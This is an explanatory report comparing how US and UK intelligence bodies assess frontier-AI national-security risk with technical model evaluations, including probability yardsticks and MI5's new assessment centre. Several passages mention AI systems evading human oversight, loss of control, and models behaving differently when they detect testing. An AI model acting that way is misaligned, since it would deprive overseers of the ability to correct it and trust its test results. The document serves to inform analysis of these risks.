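# How governments assess the national-security risk of frontier AI, and how their judgements compare with technical evaluations

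## Two ways of judging the danger from advanced AI

Governments judge the national-security risk of advanced artificial intelligence in two main ways. Intelligence services, cyber agencies and security ministries write threat assessments, which are official judgements of who or what could cause harm, how, and how likely that harm is. These judgements rest largely on reasoning about people and states. Public AI institutes, independent evaluators and AI developers run technical evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards can prevent. The testers give the system set tasks and record what happens.

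Both approaches concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing computer code to answering questions about biology. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps. The term "frontier" is relative, and a model at the frontier one year will usually have fallen behind by the next, although people may still use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses the term in much the same sense. It also distinguishes a model, which is the trained program, from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface. The difference matters for testing because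 a model may behave quite differently when content filters are added.

### Threat, hazard, vulnerability and risk

Risk has the most settled meaning of the four words. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in almost the same way. Its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for federal information systems, describes risk as typically a function of the damage an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs.

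A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to cause harm. Software flaws are the familiar kind, but NIST also counts weak governance, dependence on a particular energy source or supplier, and gaps in contingency plans. In this wider sense, even a hospital with good software is vulnerable if it cannot admit patients when its computers fail.

Official bodies define "threat" and "hazard" differently. The UK government's *Local Responder Risk assessment duty*, older guidance for emergency services and local authorities, defines hazards as non-malicious events, such as floods and industrial accidents, and threats as malicious attacks. The risk lexicon of the Office for Product Safety and Standards, a British regulator, defines a hazard more broadly as "a potential source of harm", with no condition about motive. NIST defines "threat" broadly, as any circumstance or event that could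 do damage through an information system, including human error, equipment failure and natural disaster.

If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records without being told to, that would be a hazard under the British guidance for local responders but a threat under NIST's guide. In Britain, the label affects how far ahead officials look when they judge an AI failure. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they judge malicious risks over the next two years and other risks over the next five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

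### Capability, intent and opportunity

A judgement about a hostile actor usually combines capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the actor can do, given its skills, money, equipment and access to tools. Intent is what it wants to do, and to whom. Opportunity is whether it can reach a vulnerable target. A state with powerful cyber forces is no great threat to its allies because it does not intend to harm them, and a hostile group is no great threat if it lacks the means to act.

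Officials describe opportunity in different ways. NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* balances the intent of malicious actors against their capability and the vulnerability of their potential targets, which is in effect the British measure of opportunity. It combines the three into a single likelihood score using the probability yardstick, the UK scale that ties phrases such as "highly likely" to ranges of probability.

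Intent is the hardest of the three to assess. In the 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, UK government officials acknowledged that they assessed the likelihood of malicious attacks "more subjectively" than that of natural and accidental events, for which they could sometimes use historical data and numerical models. They claimed to be objective only in assessing the attackers' capability.

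Technical evaluations also mostly measure capability. Bengio and colleagues define evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Security testers usually focus on whether a model can complete a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one. They may also examine propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, and the strength of the safeguards that should make it refuse.

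However, testers measure the capability of a model, while intelligence analysts need to know the capability of an actor. To gain a model's skill, a criminal group must get access to the model, get past its safeguards, know what to ask for, pay for the computing time and carry out whatever steps the model cannot. Uplift is the gain in a person's or group's performance at a harmful task that comes from access to an AI system, after allowing for these obstacles. Uplift studies estimate it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet connection. Of the common test designs, this one comes closest to measuring what analysts need to know, though the participants are volunteers or recruits rather than actual adversaries.

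Bengio and colleagues use a related term, marginal risk, for how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model can score very well on a dangerous task but add little marginal risk if equally good tools are already widely available.

Technical researchers treat testing an AI system and assessing the risk it poses as separate jobs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts system evaluations under one heading and downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction under another. Threat modelling, which means working out how someone could exploit or misuse a system, partly connects the two because testers can use it to choose which tasks are worth testing.

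### One test result, two sets of questions

A hypothetical case shows how the two kinds of work differ. A public AI institute gives a new model access to a simulated network like a water company's and asks it to reach the machines that control the pumps. The model succeeds in six out of ten attempts.

The tester wants to know how reliable that result is. They ask whether the model broke in by a route that would exist in a real company or found a shortcut in the simulation, how much computing time it used, and whether a human expert helped it with the difficult steps. They also ask whether it would still succeed with defenders watching the network and, if the institute tested it with its safeguards off, whether the version sold to the public would refuse the request.

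The analyst takes the six successes as given and asks who would gain from them. A foreign intelligence service that can already break into such networks may gain little more than speed. A ransomware gang with a strong motive and mediocre hackers could gain much more. The analyst therefore needs to know whether any such gang has tried to use models of this kind, which water companies run networks like the simulated one, and which have left weaknesses open. Another question is whether the gang would switch to a model that anyone can download if the developer closed the gang's accounts. NIST calls this threat shifting, in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method.

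Some arithmetic makes the division clearer. NIST describes a three-step process: estimate how likely an attack is to begin, estimate how likely an attack is to do harm once it has begun, and combine the two. The guide leaves the formula open, and multiplication is the simplest choice. Say the analyst puts the chance that the gang attacks a water company within two years at 20%, and the chance that such an attack does serious damage at 30%. The overall likelihood is then

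0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%.

If the new model raises the gang's chance of success from 30% to 45%, the likelihood becomes 9%. If the prospect of easier success also doubles the chance that the gang tries, to 40%, the likelihood becomes 18%.

The hacking test is relevant to only one of these inputs, the step from 30% to 45%, and is weak evidence even for that. Six successes in ten attempts on a simulated network do not imply a 60% chance of success against a real one, and the gang may use the model badly. The chance that the gang will try depends on its motives, finances and fear of arrest, which the institute did not test. The result also gives no indication of how severe an attack would be, measured by how many households would lose their water.

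The final figure can also stay the same when the estimated likelihood changes a lot. On the five-step likelihood scale in the UK government's National Risk Register, 6%, 9% and 18% all fall in the 5% to 25% band.

The two findings can change independently. If an informant reports that the gang has begun to study pump controls, the analyst will raise the threat assessment even though no model has changed. If next year's model succeeds in ten attempts out of ten, the analyst may still leave the assessment unchanged, because the gang has no access to the model or because the water companies have repaired the weaknesses an attack would need.

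### Three dangers

Misuse is the danger that people or states will use AI to do deliberate harm. The actors are familiar (terrorists, criminals, hostile intelligence services), and governments can judge them in the usual way, by capability, intent and opportunity. Test results help with judging capability.

A rival state might also gain a strategic advantage by developing better AI, or by using it sooner in its economy, armed forces and intelligence services. This would matter even without an attack. In its 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified yearly report to Congress, the US intelligence community treats leadership in AI and quantum computing as something that "is increasingly defining global power and influence" (quoted in Liberty Nation's *2026 annual threat assessment released*, 2026). Testing a single model can contribute only a little to such a judgement, because analysts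 also have to estimate how many advanced chips the rival has, how good its engineers are and how quickly its institutions adopt what they build. The scientific literature offers them less help here than on misuse. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on the labour market and on human autonomy), with no separate category for rivalry between states.

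The remaining danger is harm from an AI system's own actions. In a speech on 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, distinguished "potential risks posed by AI itself" from misuse by human adversaries, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. The most serious form is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any single incident.

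The concept of intent does not fit this danger well. A year earlier, McCallum had observed that AI "may never 'mean' to cause us harm" but could still do so (The Independent, *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, 2025). The nearest substitute is misalignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Unlike a terrorist's intentions, a model's propensities can be tested directly, because a tester can put the model in a contrived situation many times and watch what it does. However, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

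For accidents, where there is no adversary, NIST recommends estimating likelihood from historical evidence, empirical data or other factors, but there is no historical evidence for AI systems more capable than people. McCallum said in his 2026 speech that humans have no experience of facing an actor smarter than themselves, a point CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* also reported. An analyst therefore has no motive to trace and no long record to consult, and has to rely more on test results than when assessing a ransomware gang.

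A single event can involve more than one of these dangers. If a state sends an AI agent into a rival's power grid and the agent spreads to networks its operators did not target, what began as misuse may become loss of control.

### Who assesses what

The division of labour is roughly as follows, although the names and powers of the bodies vary from country to country.

- **Intelligence services** judge what hostile states, terrorists and other adversaries can do with AI and what they want to do with it; in the UK these are MI5, MI6 and the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.
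- **Cyber agencies**, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, judge how AI changes attacks on computer networks and advise the defenders.
- **Defence ministries** consider what AI adds to the strength of other countries' armed forces, and **interior ministries** what it means for terrorism, serious crime and public safety.
- **Public AI institutes** test frontier models on behalf of governments; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, are two of them.
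- **Independent evaluators**, which may be charities, companies or university groups, test models for developers or governments, or on their own account.
- **Developers** test their own models before and after release, and many have published frameworks that set out which safeguards they will add when a model reaches a given level of capability.

No single assessor has all the evidence, because only the developers can study a model throughout its training and only the intelligence services can compare secret reporting about an adversary with what is publicly known.

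In his October 2026 speech, McCallum announced Britain's AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which is housed at MI5 and produces all-source assessments, which combine secret intelligence with open, academic, industry and technical information. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him as saying that its purpose is to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre draws on expertise from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, and McCallum said it should help prevent agencies from issuing conflicting assessments, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe. The government still decides how to respond, and its resilience planners keep their own list of dangers in the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version is the UK government's *National Risk Register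 2026* (2026).

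## How intelligence services reach a judgement about AI

An intelligence assessment usually starts with a question from someone who has a decision to make. Analysts call this person the customer. The customer might be a minister, a military commander or an official responsible for the power grid.

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005, sets the standards for answering such questions. The post sits within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which counts over 1,700 intelligence analysts across government. American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The two sets of standards are similar enough that one description covers most of both.

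### From question to key judgement

"Is AI dangerous?" is too vague for an analyst to answer. Under the UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, analysts work with the customer to refine the question into one they can answer in the time available. The resulting question can be narrow. For example, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covers how AI would change cyber operations over the next two years but not attacks on AI tools themselves. Analysts may also begin without a request, especially to give early warning, which is useful with a new technology because customers may not yet know what to ask.

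The next step is collection. ODNI expects analysts to identify critical gaps in what they know and to work with intelligence collectors to fill them. For its work on AI, the NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. For each source, analysts have to ask whether it was in a position to know, whether its information is out of date and whether it has a motive to mislead. An AI company's account of its own model deserves the same questions as an informant's report, since the company may gain from making the model sound powerful or safe.

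All-source analysts combine this material. They must keep what a source reported separate from what they have assumed and what they conclude. American analysts must also state any assumption on which a whole judgement depends. The NCSC's 2024 assessment contains such an assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" (AI with a transformative effect on society) during the two years. Its analysts advised keeping that assumption under review. A reader who expected a breakthrough could therefore reject much of the forecast without disputing the evidence.

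Analysts then test their reasoning against rival explanations. If a criminal gang's fraudulent emails suddenly improve, the gang may have started using AI, or it may have recruited someone who writes good English. The *Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA, 2025) tell analysts to evaluate such alternatives systematically, especially when the subject is very uncertain or when an improbable outcome would have a severe impact. Analysts should also be able to think of information that would contradict their view.

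Some of the challenge is political. Both countries forbid analysts to shape a judgement to suit a policy, and the United States has an ombuds, a senior official who hears complaints about bias and politicisation. When two agencies disagree significantly, the standards in both countries require them to tell the customer.

The main conclusions go at the top of the document as key judgements. PHIA wants each analytical judgement to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that it can be checked against later events. Analysts should also explain how their key judgements differ from those in earlier assessments.

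### Putting a probability into words

British analysts express probability in words taken from the probability yardstick, which Defence Intelligence first developed in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The NCSC prints the yardstick near the front of its AI assessments. The table compares PHIA's phrases and ranges with the nearest American terms.

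| UK phrase | UK range (PHIA) | Nearest US phrase | US range (ODNI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | >0% to ≈5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | ≈10% to ≈20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | ≈25% to ≈35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | ≈40% to <50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | ≈55% to ≈75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
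| Highly likely | ≈80% to ≈90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | ≈95% to <100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British ranges have six gaps of about five points each, so the phrases cover only about 70 of the 100 points. PHIA does not say outright why, but it drew on academic research to choose terms and ranges that match, as closely as possible, what an average reader takes the words to mean. People have no sharp boundary in mind between "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", so the gaps may be there to avoid inventing one. They also mean that an analyst who privately puts a chance at 22% has to decide whether the evidence better supports "highly unlikely" or "unlikely".

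Planners who score risks cannot leave gaps between probability ranges, because every percentage needs a score. The Record reported that an earlier National Risk Register used a continuous version of the yardstick, with "remote chance" at 0–5% and "highly unlikely" at 5–25%. "Highly unlikely" could therefore cover a 22% chance in the register but not in an intelligence assessment.

The American ranges also have no gaps between them, and some words cover different odds than they do in Britain. A British analyst would call a 42% chance a "realistic possibility", while an American would call it "unlikely". The American "unlikely" spans 25 percentage points, compared with ten for the British one. British analysts also have no phrase for exactly 50%.

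### What one phrase commits the analyst to

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, describes the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25% to 35%.

The analysts judged that such attacks would probably not appear in that period, but did not rule them out. If they assigned this level of probability to twenty separate events, and were accurate, about five to seven of the events would happen. A single fully automated attack in 2026 would therefore not prove them wrong, although it would be a reason to re-examine their reasoning.

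The analysts also did not say how much damage such an attack would do or who would carry one out first. Their glossary does not define "advanced", so readers could disagree about whether a particular incident met the description. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes that year. The analysts did not call partial automation unlikely, and in the same passage they judged that skilled attackers would "almost certainly" keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack.

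Other judgements depend on an assumption. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or did not change. It gave no probability for the case in which defences improve.

### How readers understand the words

Vague wording was a problem before the yardstick existed. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a 1951 American estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant a chance of about 65%, but an official who read the estimate took the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

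An official scale for probability terms should make readers' interpretations more consistent, but only if readers apply it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published an experiment in which 924 people read statements containing the American directive's terms. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets after each term, the figure rose to 66%. Letting readers open a table in a new window, or see the range by hovering over the term, produced no substantial improvement.

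A weakness of the NCSC's published assessments is that they show the yardstick once and then use its phrases without numbers. Many readers will probably attach their own odds to "unlikely" or "realistic possibility". Printing the range beside every phrase would help, but even with the ranges printed, about a third of the interpretations in the experiment fell outside the official meaning.

### Confidence

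Analysts also state how much they trust the probability they give. Two analysts might give an attack the same low probability, one based on ten recent, independent reports and the other on a single report from two years ago. One new piece of information could easily overturn the second analyst's judgement.

PHIA calls this analytical confidence and rates it high, moderate or low. Analysts base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They should add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

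Under the directive, American analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", for example, could notice the word "high" and conclude that an attack is coming. The directive does not define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently.

### Where AI strains the method

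Analysts rely heavily on experience to judge threats. McCallum said in his October 2026 speech that he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" in 30 years at the service and had learned from them how to judge credibility and urgency, according to Rediff. Analysts have no such record for advanced AI, and even where a record exists, it may mislead. McCallum also said that many terrorists have long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have not found them easy to obtain, LBC reported. If AI removed the obstacles that stopped them, their past failures would be a poor guide to the future.

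Many of the usual methods of collecting intelligence do not apply when the actor may be a machine. An agency can learn what a terrorist cell is planning by recruiting a member or intercepting messages, but with a model it has to rely mainly on tests and logs. Analysts also have far more practice at spotting deception by people than by software.

Private companies hold most frontier AI capability, which complicates the usual questions about an actor's capability and intent. The NCSC met a similar difficulty with firms that sell hacking tools. In *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, a 2024 post on the work of the centre's assessment team, Annabel W asked how analysts should judge intent when a developer or seller is one or more steps removed from the attack and the product has legitimate uses. It was also unclear whether capability meant how sophisticated the product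 is, how well it serves the attacker, who already has it, or how many people could get it. The team decided it had to consider all of these.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers, most of whose customers have no hostile purpose. A company can also change the threat by releasing a stronger model or weakening its safeguards, even if no adversary does anything.

Speed is perhaps the most awkward problem, because a forecast can be out of date before the next one appears. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the period that the NCSC's 2024 assessment covered, the first rate implies growth of

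2^(24/8) = 8 times,

and the second of

2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34 times.

Three months of new data more than quadrupled the projection. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend. These figures measure performance on AISI's own tasks, so real attacks may not grow at the same rate.

Official publications follow a slower timetable. The NCSC's two AI assessments came out more than 15 months apart. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) used information available as of 14 March and focused mainly on the following year. At AISI's February rate, the length of task a model can complete would grow almost sixfold in those twelve months. MI5 has teams that study how adversaries might act over the next five years, and McCallum said AI was shortening their timeframes, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad's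 *British intelligence will play a leading role in confronting AI threats* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting.

### What the public version leaves out

A published assessment contains only part of the work behind it. PHIA requires analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product, with the main evidence for each judgement and any contradictory information that affects it. The NCSC's public AI assessments have no such references. Readers learn that the centre used classified intelligence but not which judgements depend on it. Without confidence ratings, they also cannot tell whether "unlikely" rests on strong evidence or on a handful of reports. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the Annual Threat Assessment, offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting".

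Speeches are harder still to interpret. LBC quotes McCallum as saying he would "attach greatest weight" to bioweapons among the misuses of AI. He may have meant that this is the most likely misuse or that it would do the most harm, and he used no phrase from the yardstick to make clear which.

All this limits any comparison with technical evaluations. If an agency publishes a milder judgement than a test result seems to justify, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its analysts had secret evidence that adversaries were struggling to use the models, finished writing before the test took place, or gave the result little weight.

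An official warning that matches a published test result may not be independent confirmation of it, because the analysts may have relied on that same test. Omissions are also hard to interpret, since an agency may leave a danger out of a public document because it is not concerned about it or because it does not want to reveal what it knows.

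## What national assessments say about advanced AI

Public assessments leave a lot out, but they show which danger officials put first, whom they see as the adversary, how far ahead they look, what evidence they are willing to cite and whether they count an AI system itself as a threat. The American intelligence community and MI5 each set out their views in 2025 and 2026, which allows comparison between the two countries and from one year to the next. The two countries are close allies with many of the same adversaries, so other governments, such as China's, may rank the dangers quite differently.

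Some of the differences between the US and UK assessments probably arise because they are different kinds of document. All the US intelligence agencies jointly write the Annual Threat Assessment, which covers threats worldwide. MI5's annual update is a speech by the head of one domestic service, who chooses what to emphasise and does not have to set out formal key judgements.

### The American assessments of 2025 and 2026

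The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment is organised by adversary, with criminals and terrorists first and hostile states second. It has no separate section on AI, but discusses it in the chapters on China and Russia as one of the technologies those states are developing and using.

US intelligence agencies judged that China "almost certainly" (95–99%) had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They cited the large number of generative models (models that produce text, images and other content) coming from Chinese developers, and said Chinese firms already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance.

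The analysts also said that China's chipmakers had produced advanced 7-nanometre chips with older equipment, but would struggle to make them well and in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns.

The 2025 edition explicitly covered misuse of AI. It said China's armed forces "probably" planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people online and support networks for attacks. It also reported that in 2024 pro-China actors had used AI-generated newsreaders, and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, to stir up arguments in the United States over drugs, immigration and abortion. Russia, it said, was making convincing deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) to spread misinformation, and had used AI-enabled equipment against drones in its war with Ukraine.

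A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community gave AI its own section, about a page long in a 34-page document, next to one on quantum computing. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described AI's place in the document as far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025. Its headline overstates the change, because AI was not among the analysts' top concerns for the US homeland in the coming year, which included organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

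The new section is mainly about competition. Three of its five paragraphs concern American leadership in AI, the supply of advanced chips and other powers' efforts to catch up. China is the only rival the analysts name. They call it the most capable competitor and credit it with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and a growing number of foreign partnerships.

The 2026 edition gives AI more prominence but offers less evidence. It gives no figures for any of China's advantages and no longer discusses which chips China can make. It repeats the 2030 aim as a plain statement, and its AI section uses none of the probability terms that American standards provide.

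They also softened a related judgement on Taiwan, whose semiconductor technology they describe as critical to the world economy. In 2025 they wrote that a conflict between China and Taiwan "would" disrupt American access to this technology, but in 2026 they changed "would" to "may" without explaining why.

Misuse gets much less attention than in 2025. One paragraph covers AI in war and intelligence. Armed forces have already used it to influence targeting, and it could help design weapons, shape cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The analysts do not say which adversary would do these things, and American forces may want to do most of them too.

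The analysts do not mention criminals or terrorists in the AI section, or AI in the sections on terrorism, cyber attack or weapons of mass destruction. In the section on weapons of mass destruction, they warn that advances in biotechnology, including synthetic biology and genome editing, could lead to new biological threats, but they do not connect this with AI.

In the neighbouring section on quantum computing, the analysts warn that a quantum computer able to break current encryption would expose financial, medical and government data, though no country has yet built one. They describe no comparably specific harm from AI, although armies already use it.

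The analysts discuss autonomy in two sentences. They call it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use AI, and they say that military and intelligence applications need "careful human engineering" to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment. Both sentences are warnings about how to build and deploy AI. The analysts do not describe a system escaping human control or estimate how likely that is.

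The time span is also unclear. The assessment as a whole focuses on the next year, but its AI section refers to "the coming years", to 2030 and to the whole century, so readers cannot tell what the analysts expect AI to change before March 2027.

### The missing disinformation

The US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment covered AI-made disinformation prominently in 2024 but barely mentioned it by 2026. According to Defense One, the 2024 edition warned that governments would probably use generative AI to repress their critics abroad, and said that AI could help develop new chemical weapons. At that year's hearing, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that Russia was using AI in its influence campaigns over Ukraine. Another official said that generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources.

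Defense One found no meaningful mention of these uses in the 2026 assessment or the hearing on it. The publication linked the omission to decisions by the Trump administration and the Republican Party to dismantle efforts against misinformation, including the closure of a State Department office.

The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Analysts may instead have concluded that other threats had grown faster, and the 2026 text still lists disinformation among Russia's methods, without mentioning AI. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, expressed a different view that week, saying that AI had taken "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate how people think, to the next level.

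### A stronger warning in the Senate

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the day of its release. Her prepared statement (ODNI, 2026) was more explicit than the assessment about both misuse and autonomy.

On misuse, Gabbard judged in her statement that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain". She gave no date or measure of how much faster attacks would become, so later events could hardly prove the judgement wrong. She did give the example of attackers who, in August 2025, used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from government bodies, health services, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries.

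Defense One reported that Gabbard had called the operation Chinese-run. Her prepared statement refers only to "cyber actors" and names no country, although she may have added one when she spoke. A state operation would support the American emphasis on rivalry with China, whereas a criminal one would be evidence of a danger that the AI section leaves out.

On autonomy, the statement refers to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". No other American passage comes as close to treating an AI system as a threat in its own right. The statement also separates the danger from the race with China, warning that wide adoption of AI would carry risks even if China overtook the United States. It does not explain how a machine might come to act in this way.

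The official American position in March 2026 therefore depends on which source is quoted. The assessment alone suggests that intelligence agencies saw AI mainly as a contest for leadership, but Gabbard also told senators about AI-assisted crime and machines acting against American interests.

### Did the assessment understate cyber risk?

Montgomery and Yang (2026), of the Washington think tank the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the agencies had understated the danger from cyber attacks. They graded the general analysis of cyber threats highly but criticized it for hedging on specific operations already under way.

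OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026) describes their complaints in more detail. They objected that the agencies had not named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns, and had said too little about Russia's record of destructive attacks.

Little of this concerns AI. Montgomery and Yang praised the agencies for presenting AI and quantum computing as technologies that strengthen adversaries' operations, and for linking them to the defence of critical infrastructure. The praise seems generous on AI, because the AI section does not mention critical infrastructure and the cyber section does not mention AI.

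The OODA Loop article is a reply by Emilio Iasiello, a private analyst with nearly 20 years' experience in cyber intelligence. He argued that the assessment exists to show how the agencies rank threats, and that describing cyber attacks more urgently than military or economic dangers could distort spending. Companies that need details about particular hackers can get them through classified channels and government briefings. Publishing more could reveal how the agencies collect information.

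His point about purpose is reasonable, but secrecy does not explain much here. The 2025 edition named both Chinese campaigns and described Volt Typhoon as an effort to gain access to critical infrastructure for use in a crisis or conflict. Secrecy also cannot explain why the cyber section omits AI, since Gabbard connected the two in unclassified testimony on the day of publication. A reader of the public assessment would underestimate how much the agencies thought AI mattered to cyber attack.

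### MI5's change of position

In Britain, MI5's public view of AI changed noticeably within a year. In October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) discussed terrorism first, then Russia, Iran and China, and came to AI only towards the end, as "one last risk". McCallum said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks.

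He then raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems evading human oversight and control. He presented this as a "next frontier" that MI5 needed to "scope out" while it dealt with existing threats. He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He said MI5, GCHQ and AISI were thinking about what defending the country might require in the years ahead.

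McCallum offered much less evidence on AI than on his other subjects. He reported that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020. In the past year MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran, and the number of people it was investigating for involvement in state threats had risen by 35%. He gave no figures or cases for hostile uses of AI. His only concrete examples of AI use concerned MI5's own work, such as searching large collections of images for one that shows a gun.

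By October 2026 he was firmer about misuse. Rediff reported that MI5 had now "caught" terrorists seeking to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that AI-enabled drones had added "a new twist". The word "caught" implies actual cases, though press accounts give no number or details. Weapons research had been one item in a list the year before. He now gave bioweapons more weight than any other misuse, although he described that danger as "not yet realised".

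His language about AI systems themselves changed too. According to LBC, he referred to "the alignment problem", AI researchers' term for the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. He called the prospect of facing something smarter than humans "genuinely novel" and said it deserved serious attention, "including in MI5". In 2025 he had spent several sentences distancing himself from scare stories before making a more limited point.

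The creation of AITAC was the most concrete change. It is the third such centre MI5 has set up, according to Elbalad, after those for terrorism and state threats, which are MI5's two main areas of work. McCallum said that it would study emerging trends and help Britain decide which AI threats to deal with first.

He still did not rank AI above human adversaries. LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026) reported that he compared the present moment with the "seismic shock" of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he was referring to a wider change in national security, in which MI5 now counters as many state threats as terrorist ones. CNA reported that MI5's state-threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade, and he called Russia "aggressor number one". As in 2025, he gave figures for state threats but relied mostly on judgement for his claims about AI.

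That judgement may be sound, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against. McCallum's 30 years of assessing threats are more relevant to terrorists' use of AI, which resembles threats he has seen before, than to the alignment problem.

### How the two countries compare

The clearest disagreement is that American analysts put national leadership in AI first, while McCallum put more weight on what hostile people might do with it. In 2025 he described Chinese cyber espionage and attempts to lure British academics into passing on technology, but he did not present AI as a race between states. In 2026 he did say that Britain must keep a "capability edge", but over anyone who means it harm, including terrorists. MI5's role may explain much of the difference, since it deals with covert threats to the UK and leaves policy choices about China to ministers.

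The two countries also described different biological threats. The American analysts wrote about government programmes, and judged that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents. McCallum was concerned that AI could help relatively unskilled people, and that it could generate new pathogens. An American planner might watch state laboratories most closely, while a British planner would also need to know whether publicly available models refuse dangerous requests.

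Gabbard and McCallum agreed more about cyber attacks. Both said AI helps attackers and defenders, and neither said which side would gain more. Unlike them, the NCSC gave probabilities and an end date for its forecasts.

National assessments also sometimes use "AI" in different senses. The American definition covers any machine that imitates human learning or problem-solving, and the 2025 passages on China include image recognition and surveillance systems as well as language models. McCallum's concern about alignment is limited to highly capable, autonomous systems. Tests of frontier models are directly relevant to that concern but have little bearing on how well Chinese surveillance cameras work.

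Neither the American passages on AI nor McCallum's 2025 speech cites a technical evaluation of a model. Press accounts of his 2026 speech report that the intelligence services were working closely with AISI, but quote no test results. The evidence in the table below consists mostly of observed uses of AI and general descriptions of what states and terrorists are doing.

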